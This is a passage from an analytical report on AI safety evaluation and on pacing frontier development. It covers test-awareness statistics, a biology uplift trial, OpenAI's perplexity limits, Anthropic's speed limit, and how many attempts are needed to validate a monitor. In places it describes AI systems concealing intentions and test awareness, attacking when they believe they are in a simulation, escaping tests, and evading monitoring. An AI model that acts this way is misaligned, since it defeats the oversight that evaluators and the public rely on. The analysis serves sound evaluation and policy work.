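If a harmful model would never recognise the test, a pass is very reassuring. If it would recognise the test 80% of the time, a pass lowers the officials' estimate only from 10% to 8.4%. The officials also don't know which row applies, because a model that conceals its intentions may also conceal its awareness of the test.

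Running more tests helps if it is partly chance whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. With ten tests, and an independent 80% chance of recognizing each, a model that passed them all would have only a 1.5% chance of being harmful. But if all ten share a feature that reveals they are tests, such as an unrealistically tidy company network, passing ten is hardly better evidence than passing one. A bigger budget can pay for more varied and realistic tests, but evaluators still need a way to check whether models mistake them for ordinary use. Records of ordinary use would provide a good comparison, but developers hold those records, so evaluators would need access to them.

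A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, even if the model may have believed that nothing was real. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet.

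### The time a laboratory trial takes

Some evaluations have to measure what people can do with a model's help. The best models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but these tests do not show whether a beginner could use the advice in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to work with AI models and the rest to rely on the internet. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

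The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. About four people (5.2%) succeeded in the AI group, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

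This is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to at least about 22%. AI could have doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 630 people, four times as many as took part. More money could pay for a trial that large, since the extra novices could work in other laboratories at the same time.

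The harder problem is the delay, because the results were published in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow nearly fivefold in eight months. These measurements mostly cover software work, so help in the laboratory may not improve as fast. But a null result for mid-2025 models is weak evidence about the models that people can use in December 2026.

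Funding could remove some of the delay. A permanent trial team could keep laboratories, safety approvals and a pool of volunteers ready, and could give officials the main results within weeks instead of waiting for a full paper. That might cut the delay from eight months to three, though time horizons would still grow about 1.8-fold in those three months. Access to the model before its release would shorten the delay further. The laboratory work itself is harder to speed up, because cells take time to grow and novices need time to make mistakes and try again.

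Another option is to start a new group of 50 novices every month, always with the newest model. Officials would always have recent results, but each group would be large enough to detect only a very large effect. Combining a year's groups would give a sample of 600, but the result would be an average across that year's models, and the newest might be much more dangerous than that.

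## Matching the pace of AI to the capacity to test it

An eight-month laboratory trial comes too late only because developers release stronger models in the meantime. A government can try to shorten the trial, but it can also require developers to delay those releases.

In the growth condition, waiting lowers C, the yearly growth in the cost of adequate evaluation. The first section described an evaluator that fell behind even though it raised both its budget and its output per pound by a fifth each year. It would keep up if AI progress slowed enough for costs to double every 23 months instead of every 12.

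### Rules that make capability wait

| Rule | What waits | If the evaluator is late |
|---|---|---|
| No release without a completed test | Sale to the public | The model stays off the market, but its developer can still use it |
| No training past a threshold without adequate safeguards | The next, more capable model | Development stops at the threshold |
| A speed limit on using AI to improve AI | Use of a new model in research on its successor | The wait ends on schedule anyway |

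Without a rule to slow AI development or release, a late test leaves the public exposed to a model that nobody outside the company has checked. A release rule, like the one for drugs in the United States, puts the burden of the delay on the developer instead, as does a training rule. A speed limit is easier to apply because it only sets a minimum time, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will test the model in that time.

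Many developers have already promised something similar. Their safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities in advance and explain how test results affect decisions about training and release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes. But each company applies its own framework and can decide that an incomplete test is good enough.

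### OpenAI's limits and their yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

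Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick, following an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

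loss = −(average of ln(probability given to the token that actually came next))

The losses below come from Pachocki's essay, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle columns follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
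| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, Pachocki expects |

Perplexity is cheap to measure, and evaluators don't need a harder test for each new generation of models. But the table also shows that perplexity is a poor measure of danger. An improvement of ten percentage points separates a chatbot from a model that solves open problems, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Setting a limit of 0.70 would therefore mean guessing what models beyond it could do.

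Under OpenAI's plan, each developer would score its own models on its own private code, and OpenAI names no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A late safety demonstration is supposed to delay the developer, but the developer would judge its own demonstration. This gives some support to the complaint by Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, that the plan is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

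That complaint is a little harsh, since OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki had also called earlier in 2026 for an international body that could slow frontier development. Such a body could do the checking that the November proposal leaves out.

### Kaplan's reply

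On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems.

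OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower on the index, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

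The first objection doesn't depend on trusting Kaplan, whose company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase had raised it four days earlier, and had also noted that developers split text into tokens differently, so their scores are not comparable. A public evaluator could make them comparable by scoring every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. It would need access to the version of each model that existed right after pretraining, which customers normally don't see.

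Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These qualities are closer than loss to what people fear, but much harder to measure. A limit on computing power would be simpler, but most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so a limit at that level would have missed them.

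### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had started the debate that September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI could make it advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

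In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law to deal with this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises how it would work for companies at or near the frontier:

- The government or licensed third parties would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do.
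- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

If evaluators are late, the power to block a developer from proceeding gives them the most protection, provided that the developer has to wait for their result. If the developer could proceed unless they objected, it would benefit from every delay in testing.

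Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). During those 14 days, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this policy hopelessly inadequate and supposes that self-improving AI might need only six more generations to reach a critical level.

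The next table adds up the waits over six generations. It also shows how many people it would take to finish one thorough audit within each wait, using the 45 to 425 months of work implied by Stein and colleagues' survey.

| Waiting period | Most it could add over six generations | People needed to finish an audit in time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 100–920 |
| 60 days | 360 days | About 23–215 |
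| 90 days | 540 days | About 15–145 |

Amodei's September essay suggests that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's 14-day wait could add less than a quarter of a year, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with older models. The arithmetic therefore supports Häggström's criticism, though Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and has separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

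A limit on the pace of AI development is also hard to enforce from outside the company. Someone has to decide whether a model that fixes a bug in training software is doing security work or forbidden research. An evaluator inside the company could look at what the model was asked to do, but would need enough technical skill to recognise a misleading description.

### Burnham's guardrails

The British proposal is broader and less definite. The G20 agreement that Burnham wants, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", would rest on four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November:

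- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent experts, perhaps from AISI, would do the measuring. But the guardrails do not specify how much access these experts would get or require a developer to wait for them, so a late evaluation would not delay the developer. AISI's planned standards could fill these gaps.

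The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about eightfold before the leaders meet.

### Competition between companies and countries

A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's short waiting period to investor pressure. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of its announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a long delay.

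A shared rule largely answers this objection, because rivals must wait too. But competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may face legal trouble, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has stalled, although Democratic leaders want a bill and their party takes control of Congress in January.

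Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six waits of 14 days would fit within that lead, but six of 90 days could use it all up if Chinese developers kept their pace. The delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger is therefore at least about as long as the lead he wants to preserve.

Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while using export controls to slow its developers. Either could work, but an agreement requires each side to verify what the other is training, and export controls give China a reason to refuse one. If Chinese developers learn from American models, American delays might also slow them somewhat, though nobody knows by how much.

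### Models that a release rule misses

A release rule does not cover models a company keeps for itself. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last well above Fable 5.2 in general ability. Such a model could speed up research or escape from a test long before anyone tried to sell it. Amodei would therefore require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. To enforce this, evaluators would need access inside the company, because otherwise they might not know which models exist.

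Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so a release rule for these models would have to be especially strict. It would work only if the countries that produce them adopted it. A limit that binds only American companies would gain little more time than the four to seven months by which Chinese open models trail closed ones.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Waiting also delays whatever good the models would do. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

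Suppose that a new generation of AI would save a million lives a year. A 90-day delay would then mean about 250,000 more deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost only if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Both starting figures are invented, and small changes to either could reverse the answer. But a rule can reduce this loss by letting people keep using existing models and by exempting low-risk medical uses.

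### The evaluation that limits require

Any limit that depends on capability or safeguards can work only if someone can measure them. Open Philanthropy makes this point about company commitments, and it applies equally to laws. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* adds that developers justify releases partly by showing an upper bound on the risk, which a saturated benchmark no longer provides.

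OpenAI's first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the agreed standard were that monitoring must catch at least 99% of harmful actions, evaluators would need to see the monitor catch all of 299 realistic attempts to be 95% confident that it met the standard. A standard of 99.9% would take nearly 3,000 attempts. People outside the company would have to supply the attempts, because a developer could choose ones that its monitor was sure to catch. They would also need to supply a new set for a more capable model.

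If models had to be tested before release, an underfunded evaluator would also delay them. Suppose developers submitted 12 models a year and the evaluator could test only 10. After three years, six models would be waiting, and a newly submitted one would wait more than seven months for its test to begin. Developers would then press ministers to waive the test or press the evaluator to rush it.

The time gained by limiting AI is useful only if there are people who can work on the problem. Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that researchers can learn this from today's models. During a one-year delay, AISI's technical staff could do more than 100 person-years of work on new testing methods. The American centre could do about 18 on its regular budget of $10 million.
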